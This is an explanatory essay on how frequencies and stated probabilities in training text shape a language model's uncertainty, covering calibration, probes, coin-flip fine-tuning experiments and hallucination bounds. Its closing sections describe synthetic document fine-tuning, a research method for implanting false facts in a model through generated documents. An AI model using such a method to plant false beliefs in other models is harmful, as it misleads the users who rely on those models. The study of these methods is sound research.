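# How frequencies and stated probabilities in training data shape a language model's uncertainty, and why they are hard to tell apart

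## Frequencies, stated probabilities and the ways to read a model's uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, many of which discuss uncertain matters, such as whether a drug works, who will win an election, or when a road will reopen. That uncertainty can reach the model in two forms. The documents may disagree, with some share of them asserting a claim and the rest denying it. Or a single document may state how likely the claim is, as in "there is a 70% chance of rain" or "the talks will probably fail".

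The first form, *frequency evidence*, is the proportion in which outcomes or claims occur across a body of text, when no sentence states that proportion. The second, an *asserted probability*, is a sentence that gives the likelihood of something in numbers or words. *Hedges* are words such as "probably", "perhaps" and "likely" that weaken a claim.

People can learn roughly the same thing from seven out of ten columnists predicting a rate cut as from one economist putting the chance of a cut at 70%. When a language model is trained, the frequency and the stated probability affect its predictions of different words, and a measurement that detects one effect can miss the other entirely. Ordinary text also tends to contain both together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically.

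### What next-token training rewards

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the network takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers summing to 1. Each number is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. In training, an algorithm compares these estimates with the token that came next in a real document, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the true token, and the average penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*.

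Suppose that one context recurs many times in the training text. A first continuation follows it in a fraction f of cases and a second continuation in the remaining 1 − f. If the model gives the first continuation probability q, the average loss and its slope are

L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

L′(q) = −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q) = (q − f) / [q(1 − q)]

The slope is negative when q is below f and positive when q is above it, so the loss is smallest at q = f. With f = 0.7 and natural logarithms, a model that gives 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 per prediction. One that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, and one that gives 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. Overconfidence raises the loss because the minority continuation still appears 30% of the time. The formula doesn't take into account whether the first continuation is true, so training on bare claims pushes a model to copy the proportion in which people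 wrote them.

The result holds only if the network is flexible enough to reach the minimum, and f is a proportion *within a context*. If the affirmative sentences come from newspapers and the denials from an internet forum, a model lowers its loss further by learning a separate proportion for each. If the network trains many times on the same few documents, it can memorise which opening goes with which ending. Its loss then drops below 0.61, and the formula no longer predicts how the model will respond to a prompt that matches none of the openings.

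### Three bodies of text about one bridge

Suppose a bridge may close next year, and we have three sets of 100 documents about it. For simplicity, we treat each percentage as one token.

| Body | Sentences in the 100 documents | Best probabilities after an opening "The bridge will" | Best probabilities after an opening "There is a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 with "The bridge will close", 30 with "The bridge will not close" | "close" 0.7, "not" 0.3 | no constraint |
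| B | 100 with "There is a 70% chance that the bridge will close" | no constraint | "70%" 1.0 |
| C | 50 with "There is a 90% chance…", 50 with "There is a 50% chance…" | no constraint | "90%" 0.5, "50%" 0.5 |

Body A is the case in the derivation. The documents in body B all repeat the same sentence, so the loss falls towards zero as the model learns to produce it, including the token "70%". But no document in B opens with "The bridge will", so the probability the model gives "close" after those words does not affect the loss. The model could set that probability to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.99 and fit B equally well.

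The probability the model gives "close" in the bare sentence after training on B therefore depends on how it generalises, which only an experiment can determine. Several outcomes are plausible. In B, "the bridge will" always comes before "close", so a network that relies on local wording would also give a probability near 1 in the bare sentence. The model might instead give 0.7 if the rest of the training text taught it that events with a 70% forecast happen, and are reported as having happened, about seven times in ten. If it imitates human writers, the figure would be well above 0.7, because someone who thinks closure 70% likely but writes an unqualified prediction will nearly always predict closure.

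Body C also averages 70%, but training on it never rewards the token "70%". A model that fits C perfectly would write "90%" in half its answers and "50%" in the other half, so its numbers would have the same mean as after training on B but quite a different spread. Someone who looked only at the most probable number would report 90 or 50, depending on a tiny difference between their probabilities. The simple mean is also only one way to merge two forecasts. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. C is a mixed case because it contains evidence of how frequently people state each probability.

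Conversely, no document in A contains a percentage. To answer "70%" when a user asks for the chance of closure, a model trained on A would have to convert a proportion spread across 100 separate documents into a numeral, which the loss on A never required.

Hedges make a model's next-word probabilities even harder to interpret. Suppose 30 documents read "The bridge will close", 40 read "The bridge will probably close" and 30 read "The bridge will not close". After "The bridge will", the best probability for "close" is now 0.3, because "probably" has a probability of 0.4. Seventy of the 100 writers still expect the bridge to close, so anyone who reads 0.3 as the chance of closure will be badly wrong.

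### Four ways to get a probability out of a model

A *readout* is a way of getting a probability out of a model. The *continuation probability* is the probability the model assigns to an outcome as the next piece of text. For a phrase of several tokens, a researcher multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens, each given all the tokens before it. If a company does not release token probabilities, a researcher can estimate the continuation probability by sampling repeatedly. For example, if "close" comes up in 68 of 100 runs, its continuation probability is about 0.68.

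Two things complicate this readout. The first is *temperature*, a setting that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. With only two possible continuations, a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 becomes about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.60 at temperature 2. The user picks the setting, so Keeling and Street suggest holding it at the value used in training, usually 1. The second is that one meaning has many wordings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same. One prompt may give these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt 0.20 and 0.40. The total for the shared meaning is 0.60 both times, although the most probable phrase has changed. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms works here, but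 it works less well for hedged phrases, since it is unclear how much of the probability of "will probably close" should count towards "will close".

The *stated estimate* is the probability the model writes when a user asks for one. For example, a user asks "What is the chance that the bridge will close?" and the model answers "70%." Because the answer is text, the model assigns probability to many possible numerals, and each reply is one draw from that distribution. Researchers may record one draw, the most probable numeral, or the mean over all numerals from 0 to 100. After training on body C, one draw could be 50, the most probable numeral 90, and the mean 70.

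*Verbal confidence* is the model's statement, in numbers or words, of how likely its answer is to be right. It is easy to confuse with a stated estimate because both can be "70%". If the model answers "the bridge will close", its verbal confidence should match its estimate of the chance that the bridge closes. But if it answers "the chance is 70%", its verbal confidence is about whether 70% is the right figure, and could reasonably be 20% or 95%.

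An *activation probe* bypasses the model's output. As the network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A researcher records these for many questions and fits a simple function, usually a weighted sum, to predict some quantity from them, such as whether the model's answer was correct. The researcher then applies the function to new questions. What a probe measures depends on the quantity it was fitted to, so a probe fitted to the correctness of trivia answers doesn't measure the chance that a bridge closes. The term *internal probability* covers both continuation probabilities and degrees of belief that researchers decode from activations. Using the term need not imply that the model has beliefs in the human sense. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such beliefs but find the evidence inconclusive.

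### Why the readouts can disagree

One reason two readouts of a model's uncertainty can disagree is that training can change the words one of them measures without changing the words the other measures. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed a disagreement between readouts in *Same Answer, Different Future*, where the same evidence about a coin could change a model's continuation but barely change its estimate.

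Another reason lies inside the network. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, had Google's model Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. Six measures built from the answers' token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in those ratings, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. So this model's verbal confidence mostly reflects something other than its token probabilities. The token probabilities still separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than the verbal ratings did.

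In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts and another to the confidence it stated. Both worked, but in the 7-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, the probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If accuracy and stated confidence occupy separate directions, one can change without the other.

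A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, decoded confidence from positions in the text where altering the activations did not change the model's ratings. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes beat verbal confidence in all three domains it covers. The model may hold information it fails to express, but a probe also has the advantage of being fitted to labelled examples, which an untrained verbal report lacks.

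### The text, the world and the best answer

Even with a perfect model and a perfect way to read its probabilities, we would still need to know what those probabilities measure. Wagner and Abend (2026) distinguish three targets in *Express Your Doubts*. The distribution of texts is how often people write each thing, and the distribution of events is how often each thing happens. The third target is the best single answer, meaning the response that scores highest, and a model that aims for it should put all its probability on that response. For a coin that favours heads, the first target combines the coin's bias with people's tendency to write "heads", the second is the bias itself, and the third is "heads" every time.

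The third target follows from arithmetic. If the bridge has a 0.7 chance of closing and a model predicts closure with probability q, the model is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). Setting q to 0.7 to match the chance of closure gives 58% accuracy, while always predicting closure gives 70%. Rewarding a model for correct answers can therefore move its continuation probability away from the event's probability, so a figure near 1 need not mean that the model's estimate of the bridge's chance of closing is wrong.

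Frequencies in text also differ from those in the world because writers leave out what is obvious and dwell on what is odd. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Text also contains people's mistaken beliefs. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that reproduces public opinion on the shape of the Earth and gives a 10% probability to a flat one. They object that a model with access to the science should give no such figure. On their account, a continuation probability matches the world only when the writers' beliefs match the facts and the writers also report those beliefs, or the outcomes they saw, in their true proportions.

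They conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it. Rewarding a model for accuracy does not push it to distort this estimate, because the accurate answer to "how likely?" is the event's actual probability. They concede that models' estimates today are often poor, but they attribute this to flaws in the models that better training could fix.

Dixon's experiments count against this as practical advice. With text drawn from economic and financial series, probabilities derived from the models' phrases did better than the numbers the same models printed. But Dixon had to group synonyms and then fit a correction to the phrase probabilities on cases with a reference answer. The two works disagree about which readout is the better starting point. They agree on the point that matters for the bridge, which is that raw uncertainty over words is not uncertainty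 about the world, so a probability of 0.7 on the word "close" is a fact about text until someone shows otherwise.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities assigned to events and how often those events occur. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so checking it requires the outcomes of many days with the same forecast. A calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

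Next-token training tends to produce calibration as a by-product, for the same reason that it leads models to reproduce proportions in their training data. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gives its top answer a 70% probability on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. The model could reduce its loss by lowering that probability on all such questions, and they argue that training would probably already have made such a simple improvement. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, grouping sampled answers by meaning. *Base* models, which have had only next-token training on general text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

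That supports treating text probabilities as world probabilities only where most of the text is correct. The argument assumes that the test questions resemble a fair-sized part of the training text. Most of what people write about trivia and school mathematics is correct, so the text and the facts nearly coincide. For a disputed forecast, the text may not match the facts even if the assumption holds. A model that gives 0.7 after training on body A matches its documents exactly, but whether 0.7 also matches what happens to the bridges depends on the people who wrote those documents.

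Later training usually disturbs the agreement. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, and often through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses rather than the distribution over them, so it favours concentrating probability on the response with the highest reward. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same loss of calibration in assistant models, and also in base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The correction can be large. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 to match the probabilities of the assistant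 model GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers to its accuracy.

Anyone testing how training text shapes uncertainty therefore has to specify which kind of model they start from. A continuation probability of 0.95 after fine-tuning on body A might come from the documents or from an assistant model's earlier tendency to commit to one answer.

### Evidence in training and evidence in a prompt

Someone could also paste the 100 documents of body A into a *prompt*, the text a user supplies when running the model. Training on a document changes the network's parameters, and the change persists in later conversations that don't include the document. A prompt, by contrast, leaves the parameters fixed and changes only the input from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, so its influence ends when it is removed from the input.

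The derivation above applies only to the first process. When the documents are in a prompt, no loss penalises the model for giving "close" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7. Any tendency to follow the proportion in a prompt has to come from earlier training, in which the opening of a document often helped to predict the rest. A prompt does make it easier for the model to produce a number, because all 100 documents are in view at once and the model can count them. After training on A, the model can no longer do this, because the 70 and the 30 remain only as small adjustments to its parameters.

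## Coin flips in training data: frequencies without any stated probability

A model can sometimes answer questions about the proportions in its training documents even though it can't count those documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with coins. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of single flips, without any document that stated a coin's bias, and then asked the models about the bias. The flips correspond to body A, the conflicting documents about the bridge, except that the researchers knew the right answer for the coins.

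### The coin experiment

Each training document was a short Python program that flipped a coin once, followed by the program's output. The simplest program printed the result of the flip, H or T. Another printed "success" or "fail" for a bet on the flip, and another printed "Yes" or "No" depending on whether the coin had landed tails. The researchers wrote 15 such programs for each of four coins, named KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. The loss covered only the output, so the model was not trained to predict the text of the programs.

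Two of the coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The favoured side came up with probability 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the other half. The pairing of names and biases changed from run to run, so a model could not infer a coin's bias from its name. The researchers trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 of GPT-4, each with four passes over 6,000 documents, or 1,500 flips per coin. The bias appeared in the documents only as a proportion. For a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads, a given program ended in heads four times as often as in tails.

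The researchers then asked the models six kinds of questions. Most were multiple choice, and the score was the average probability a model assigned to the right answer.

| Question | Form of the answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Is this coin more or less likely to land heads? | one of two options | 0.5 |
| How much do you bet on heads? | 25 or 75 | 0.5 |
| Which coin should I use to get heads? | one of four coins | 0.25 |
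| Is this coin fair or biased? | one of two options | the probability of "biased" for the fair coins |
| In 100 flips, did it more likely land heads 70 times or 80? | one of two options | 0.5 |
| Write the code for this coin, including its chance of heads | a number | average score over all pairings of coins and targets |

GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on the questions about the direction of the bias but could not tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did very well on both. The two models predicted flips about equally well, so GPT-4's lead did not come from a closer fit to the training data. Both models scored above the baseline but low on the last two questions in the table, which concern the size of the bias. The researchers also asked directly for the probability of heads, but asking for code worked slightly better.

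The choice between 70 and 80 heads tests whether the models could distinguish similar biases. An ideal observer who knows that a coin's bias is either 0.7 or 0.8 needs at least 122 flips to pick the right one 90% of the time, so a model that separates the two must have combined evidence from many documents. All 32 models gave more probability to 80 than to 70, whichever coins they had trained on. But the models trained on 0.8 coins favored 80 more strongly, and the probabilities were enough to sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models into the right group. The probabilities therefore reflected the size of the bias, although a user who saw only the most probable option would have got "80" every time. The request for code can't show whether a model distinguished the two biases, because any number within 0.1 of the true value counted as correct, and 0.75 passes for both coins.

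### From the flips to the stated estimate

As with body A, nothing in the loss required the models to change these answers, but they changed anyway. Frequency evidence can therefore affect a model's answers about a probability as well as its continuation probability. A general boost to the token "H" can't explain the result, because the researchers asked about tails as well as heads, swapped the order of the options, and used answers that were option letters, amounts of money or code. I find the evidence for direction much stronger than the evidence for size, where the models' numbers were poor.

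The numbers may have been poor because the models had learned the wrong proportions. For coins with true biases of 0.7 and 0.8, the models gave the favoured outcome average probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.97. By the formula for the loss, a model that gives 0.97 to an outcome with a frequency of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.73. The minimum is 0.50, and a model that ignored the bias and always gave 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. Memorising individual documents can't be the cause, because the same 60 openings recur with both endings.

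Treutlein and colleagues do not know what causes the overshoot, but they suggest two possibilities. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may do something undisclosed, or the reinforcement learning that turned the models into assistants may have left them prone to exaggerate. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation in general terms, describing models trained on human feedback as overconfident. The overshoot is not inevitable. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models on samples from mathematical distributions brought their outputs closer to the intended distributions, including types of distribution absent from the training. However, the prompts in that study asked for samples from a particular distribution, whereas the coin programs gave no hint of one.

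If the stated estimates follow the learned probabilities, a model that has learned 0.97 should write something near 0.97. To test this, the researchers rescored the answers against the learned values. GPT-4's score on the code question rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so it is unclear from this experiment whether a model's stated number comes from its own continuation probability.

### The same flips in a prompt, and later work

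When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents into a prompt, GPT-3.5 did essentially no better than the baseline on the coin questions. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had worked out the bias during training, since a model that fails with 200 flips in its prompt is unlikely to recall flips from training and tally them when asked. The result is weak evidence about prompts in general, because the researchers picked the tasks to highlight learning from training data, did not let the model reason step by step, and saw better results from GPT-4 in preliminary tests. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) studies coin flips in prompts using newer models.

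They also warn that the effect is unreliable. Results varied between runs and with the wording of questions, and the training sets were built for the experiment, with a unique name for each coin. Another of their tasks used no such names. Each document showed three input-output pairs from one of two equally common arithmetic functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3". The fine-tuned models reproduced this mixture almost perfectly. When asked which functions they had been trained on, they beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. This shows that a model can copy a distribution well and still describe it badly, though an even split can't reveal an overshoot.

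GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, so the coin results are best read as evidence that the effect can occur, not of how strong it is today. Later experiments have extended the general finding to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models fine-tuned to always take the risky option could then report that they were risk-seeking. This is simpler to report than a coin's bias, because every training example shows the risky choice and the model has no proportion to estimate.

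### How exactly models copy frequencies

Outsiders cannot inspect how OpenAI fine-tunes its models, but researchers can train small models from scratch on artificial text, where they know the correct probability of every sentence. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (2026), Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues used an artificial language made up of the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. They drew numbers from a chosen distribution, trained a model with 6.3 million parameters on them, and compared its probabilities with the true ones. The training sample was a tenth the size of the language, so the model had to generalise to numbers it had not seen.

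The model often matched the training distribution well. When all numbers were equally likely, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the two distributions, fell from 0.228 early in training to 0.004. Given how the researchers estimated it, that corresponds to a typical error of about 9% in a number's probability. The model also did well when probability rose steadily with the size of the number, and when it rose and fell in a wave that repeated every ten numbers. For a bell-shaped distribution around one million, the divergence stayed high, at 25, which the researchers attributed to the measure's sensitivity to tiny probabilities. Their plot shows the curves for the two distributions close together.

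The model failed to learn a distribution shaped like a wave that repeated every three numbers. Numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 were about 14 times as likely as numbers that leave a remainder of 2, yet the model gave them all roughly the same probability. The last word of a number shows where it falls in a cycle of ten, but no single word shows its remainder when divided by 3. A network can copy the proportion within a context only if it can recognise the context. Otherwise it predicts an average, which may be right overall but badly wrong for each case. A larger model might well learn the rule.

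The model also gave too much probability to short numbers that often occur inside longer ones. "One" was the worst case, followed by others such as "ten" and "twenty". About 1.1 million numbers in the language begin with the word "one", including everything from one million to 1,999,999, but only the number 1 ends there. The text should therefore end after an opening "one" about once in 1.1 million cases. In longer numbers, such as "three hundred and one", the word very often comes last, and the model partly carried this pattern over to the opening position.

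In body B, the words "the bridge will close" occur only inside a longer sentence. If Ranga and colleagues' result carries over to ordinary language, as they suspect, training on B would also raise the probability that the model gives to those words on their own, whatever percentage preceded them in training. This is a guess, because their experiment had no sentences about likelihood.

### Rare contexts and unseen sentences

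A proportion based on a handful of examples is a poor guide to the underlying probability. If a context has occurred twice, both times with the ending A, the observed proportion is 1, and copying it exactly would be rash. Statisticians deal with this by *partial pooling*, which moves the estimate for a rare context towards the average for similar contexts:

estimate = (n × own proportion + k × group average) / (n + k)

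Here n is the number of observations in the context, and k is larger when similar contexts behave alike. With k = 5 and a group average of 0.4, seeing A in two out of two observations gives an estimate of 0.57, and seeing it in 90 out of 100 gives 0.88.

*Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, behaves similarly. The model was trained on 1,000 three-word strings from an artificial language. Each string had an invented word, then X or Y, then A or B, and each invented word had its own probability of leading to A. After one pass through the strings, the model had learned only the averages for X and Y. With more passes it learned to distinguish the individual words, relying on the group average most when a word was rare. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities after 11 passes, then got worse as it relied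 less on the group average. The amount of training therefore affects whether a continuation probability reflects the group average, a sensible compromise between that average and the word's own frequencies, or chance variation in a small sample.

The probabilities of sentences that never appear in training are even harder to learn. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used one language model to generate an artificial language, which let them compute the true probability of any sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from it. After about five passes, a GPT-2 model gave nearly the right probability to the sentences in its training set, both common and rare. It gave too little to new sentences from the same language, and the shortfall was greatest for the rarest. Training on 30 million sentences reduced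 the error but did not eliminate it. Some of the missing probability had gone to garbled strings, such as sentences with words swapped or deleted.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that even a model that estimates the probability of unseen text well will generate falsehoods. Suppose 1,000 documents each report one fact, and 200 of those facts appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate then puts the chance that the next document reports a new fact at about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A model that matches the distribution of text must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. If it can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

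The theorem makes this precise. Let m be the *monofact rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The hallucination rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, and s is defined so that false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among statements to which it gives similar probabilities, the average probability matches how often those statements occur in the language. With a million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact and δ = 0.01, the last two terms come to less than 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 0.20 would produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time.

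The result rests on several assumptions:

- The documents are independent draws from a distribution that does not change, and each contains at most one relevant statement.
- The training text contains only facts.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) explains this condition as the absence of any reliable signal, outside the training text, that separates facts from falsehoods.
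- The model generates text without a prompt.

The equal-likelihood condition restricts the theorem to arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Sums follow rules that a model can learn, so the theorem doesn't explain errors in arithmetic. It also doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, because further training can reduce falsehoods at the expense of calibration. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound can't be much higher in general by constructing a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most m.

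Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts recurred in the training text. In simple models that predict each word from the one before, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay well below the monofact rate. They then fine-tuned T5-small, a small transformer, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of them ten times near the end. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40% while miscalibration increased. In two GPT-2 models, repetition reduced hallucinations only at the start of training, by 8–10%. The repeated biographies changed what the models generated even though they added no new information.

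All of these biographies counted as true, as in the theorem. Kalai and Vempala note that they could drop the facts-only assumption without changing their results, since the argument concerns statements missing from the training text. Without it, though, the bound doesn't include errors that come from copying false documents. The bound also treats each statement as either true or false, so it doesn't address whether a model should believe a document that gives something a 70% chance.

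The two sentences in Body A appear 70 and 30 times, so neither is a monofact, m is zero, and the theorem allows a hallucination rate of zero. But a model that copies these proportions exactly will make a false prediction 30% of the time if the bridge closes and 70% of the time if it stays open.

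## Training on documents that contradict one another or look unreliable

Real documents contradict one another, unlike those in the hallucination theorem. The loss formula predicts that a model will copy the proportion of documents on each side. Trained networks might still favour claims that are true, plausible or made by a careful writer, because they have to generalise beyond the contexts they have seen. Researchers have tested for such preferences by controlling what the documents assert and how they look.

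### Correct and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. In one version the errors were random. A typical problem had about 12 possible wrong solutions, and the corpus included one of them. In another, all the wrong solutions for a given type of problem came from the same false rule.

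Half of the solutions to each problem are correct, so a model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5. It is less obvious what such a model does with the other half. If it has memorised which error came with which problem, that error gets 0.5. If it has learned only that errors come in N equally common forms, each form gets 0.5/N. Krestnikov's measure covers both cases by adding up every error that could have occurred:

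share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N)]

The errors sum to 0.5 either way, so a model that copies frequencies scores 0.5 for any N. A higher score means the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency alone would predict.

The usual test compares the correct solution with one error and counts how often the correct one is more probable. With 12 equally common errors, a model that copies frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct solution and about 0.04 to each error, so the correct solution is more probable in every comparison even though the model has no preference for the truth. The same thing could happen with the bridge if 50 documents predict that it will close in May and the other 50 are spread evenly over ten other months. May would be predicted ten times as often as any other month, although half of the documents predict a different one.

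| Parameters | Random errors, usual test | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions are equally long, because longer texts tend to get less probability.

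With random errors, the largest model in the table favoured correct solutions by only 9 points, whereas the usual test suggests 37. The smaller models' low shares don't show a preference for errors, because small models assign some probability to text that never occurred in training. Even after training on a related corpus with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

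At every size, the models preferred the single false rule about as often as the correct one. Krestnikov found the same in Wikipedia paragraphs after replacing names consistently, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and in 90% at 80 to 20. The usual test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

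When training documents are evenly split between two answers, the conflict may not show in a model's middle layers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, which might, for example, name different universities. They converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities and measured their *entropy*, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell in the same way with and without the conflicting biographies until layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the model trained without conflicts and rose towards 1 in the other. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, so if the figures are in bits, the model's final probabilities were close to the proportions in its training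 text.

### Errors that a model can predict

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has since withdrawn. Training a model to predict text also makes it better at compressing text, and random errors are hard to compress because each has to be memorised separately. On this account, a model should favour the truth more strongly over a complicated false rule than over a simple one. But when Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, the correct share at 86 million parameters fell from 55.6% to 51.3% instead of rising. Another experiment had seemed to support the account because the score on the usual test rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one, but the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

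The share did depend on whether a model could predict which error a problem would come with. Krestnikov tested this in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scoring them all against the same set of possible errors.

| How the corpus picked each error | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
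| By the sum of two or three last digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By a formula that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |

A share below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the model prefers the false rule. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct solution had 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the false rule's error. Combining the two averages gives roughly 43% for the correct solution, 23% for the false rule's error and a third for other errors. The model may have been less sure of its arithmetic, and the saved results can't show whether that or a preference for the false rule explains the low share.

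These effects are only a few points in size and come from small models trained on artificial mathematics. They suggest that, contrary to the loss formula's prediction, scattered mistakes can count for a little less than their frequency. A consistent falsehood usually counts in full, but the false rule with one constant is an unexplained exception. It was perfectly consistent and still counted for somewhat less than its frequency, as the share of 55.6% shows.

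### Implanting a false fact with synthetic documents

Documents can also agree with one another but contradict what a model learned earlier. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* using *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a method for making a model treat a false fact as true. One false fact is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact holds. A language model then lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents, and criticises and revises them.

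The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document opened with a fixed tag that did not count towards the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and some were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were false versions of news events, dated before or after the end of the model's original training data.

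The tests included direct questions about the fact and tasks that relied on it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the model was told that its fine-tuning had included something false, or it debated another language model that argued against the fact. The fine-tuned models used most of the false facts and kept to them when challenged, although they often abandoned the egregious ones. Models that had the false fact only in a prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged.

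To produce these scores, Slocum and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out ambiguous replies. A belief rate of 80% means that four in five of the clear replies fitted the false fact, not that the tested model would give that fact an 80% chance of being true. The scoring may also remove replies that express uncertainty, such as one that recommends "somewhere between 350 and 450".

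### Reading implanted beliefs from activations

A model could also act on a false fact while still representing it as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe to separate true from false answers to 200 ordinary quiz questions, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. For most facts, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original version as false. But it gave the same result for models that had the fact only in a prompt, and those models abandoned the fact when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a lasting change.

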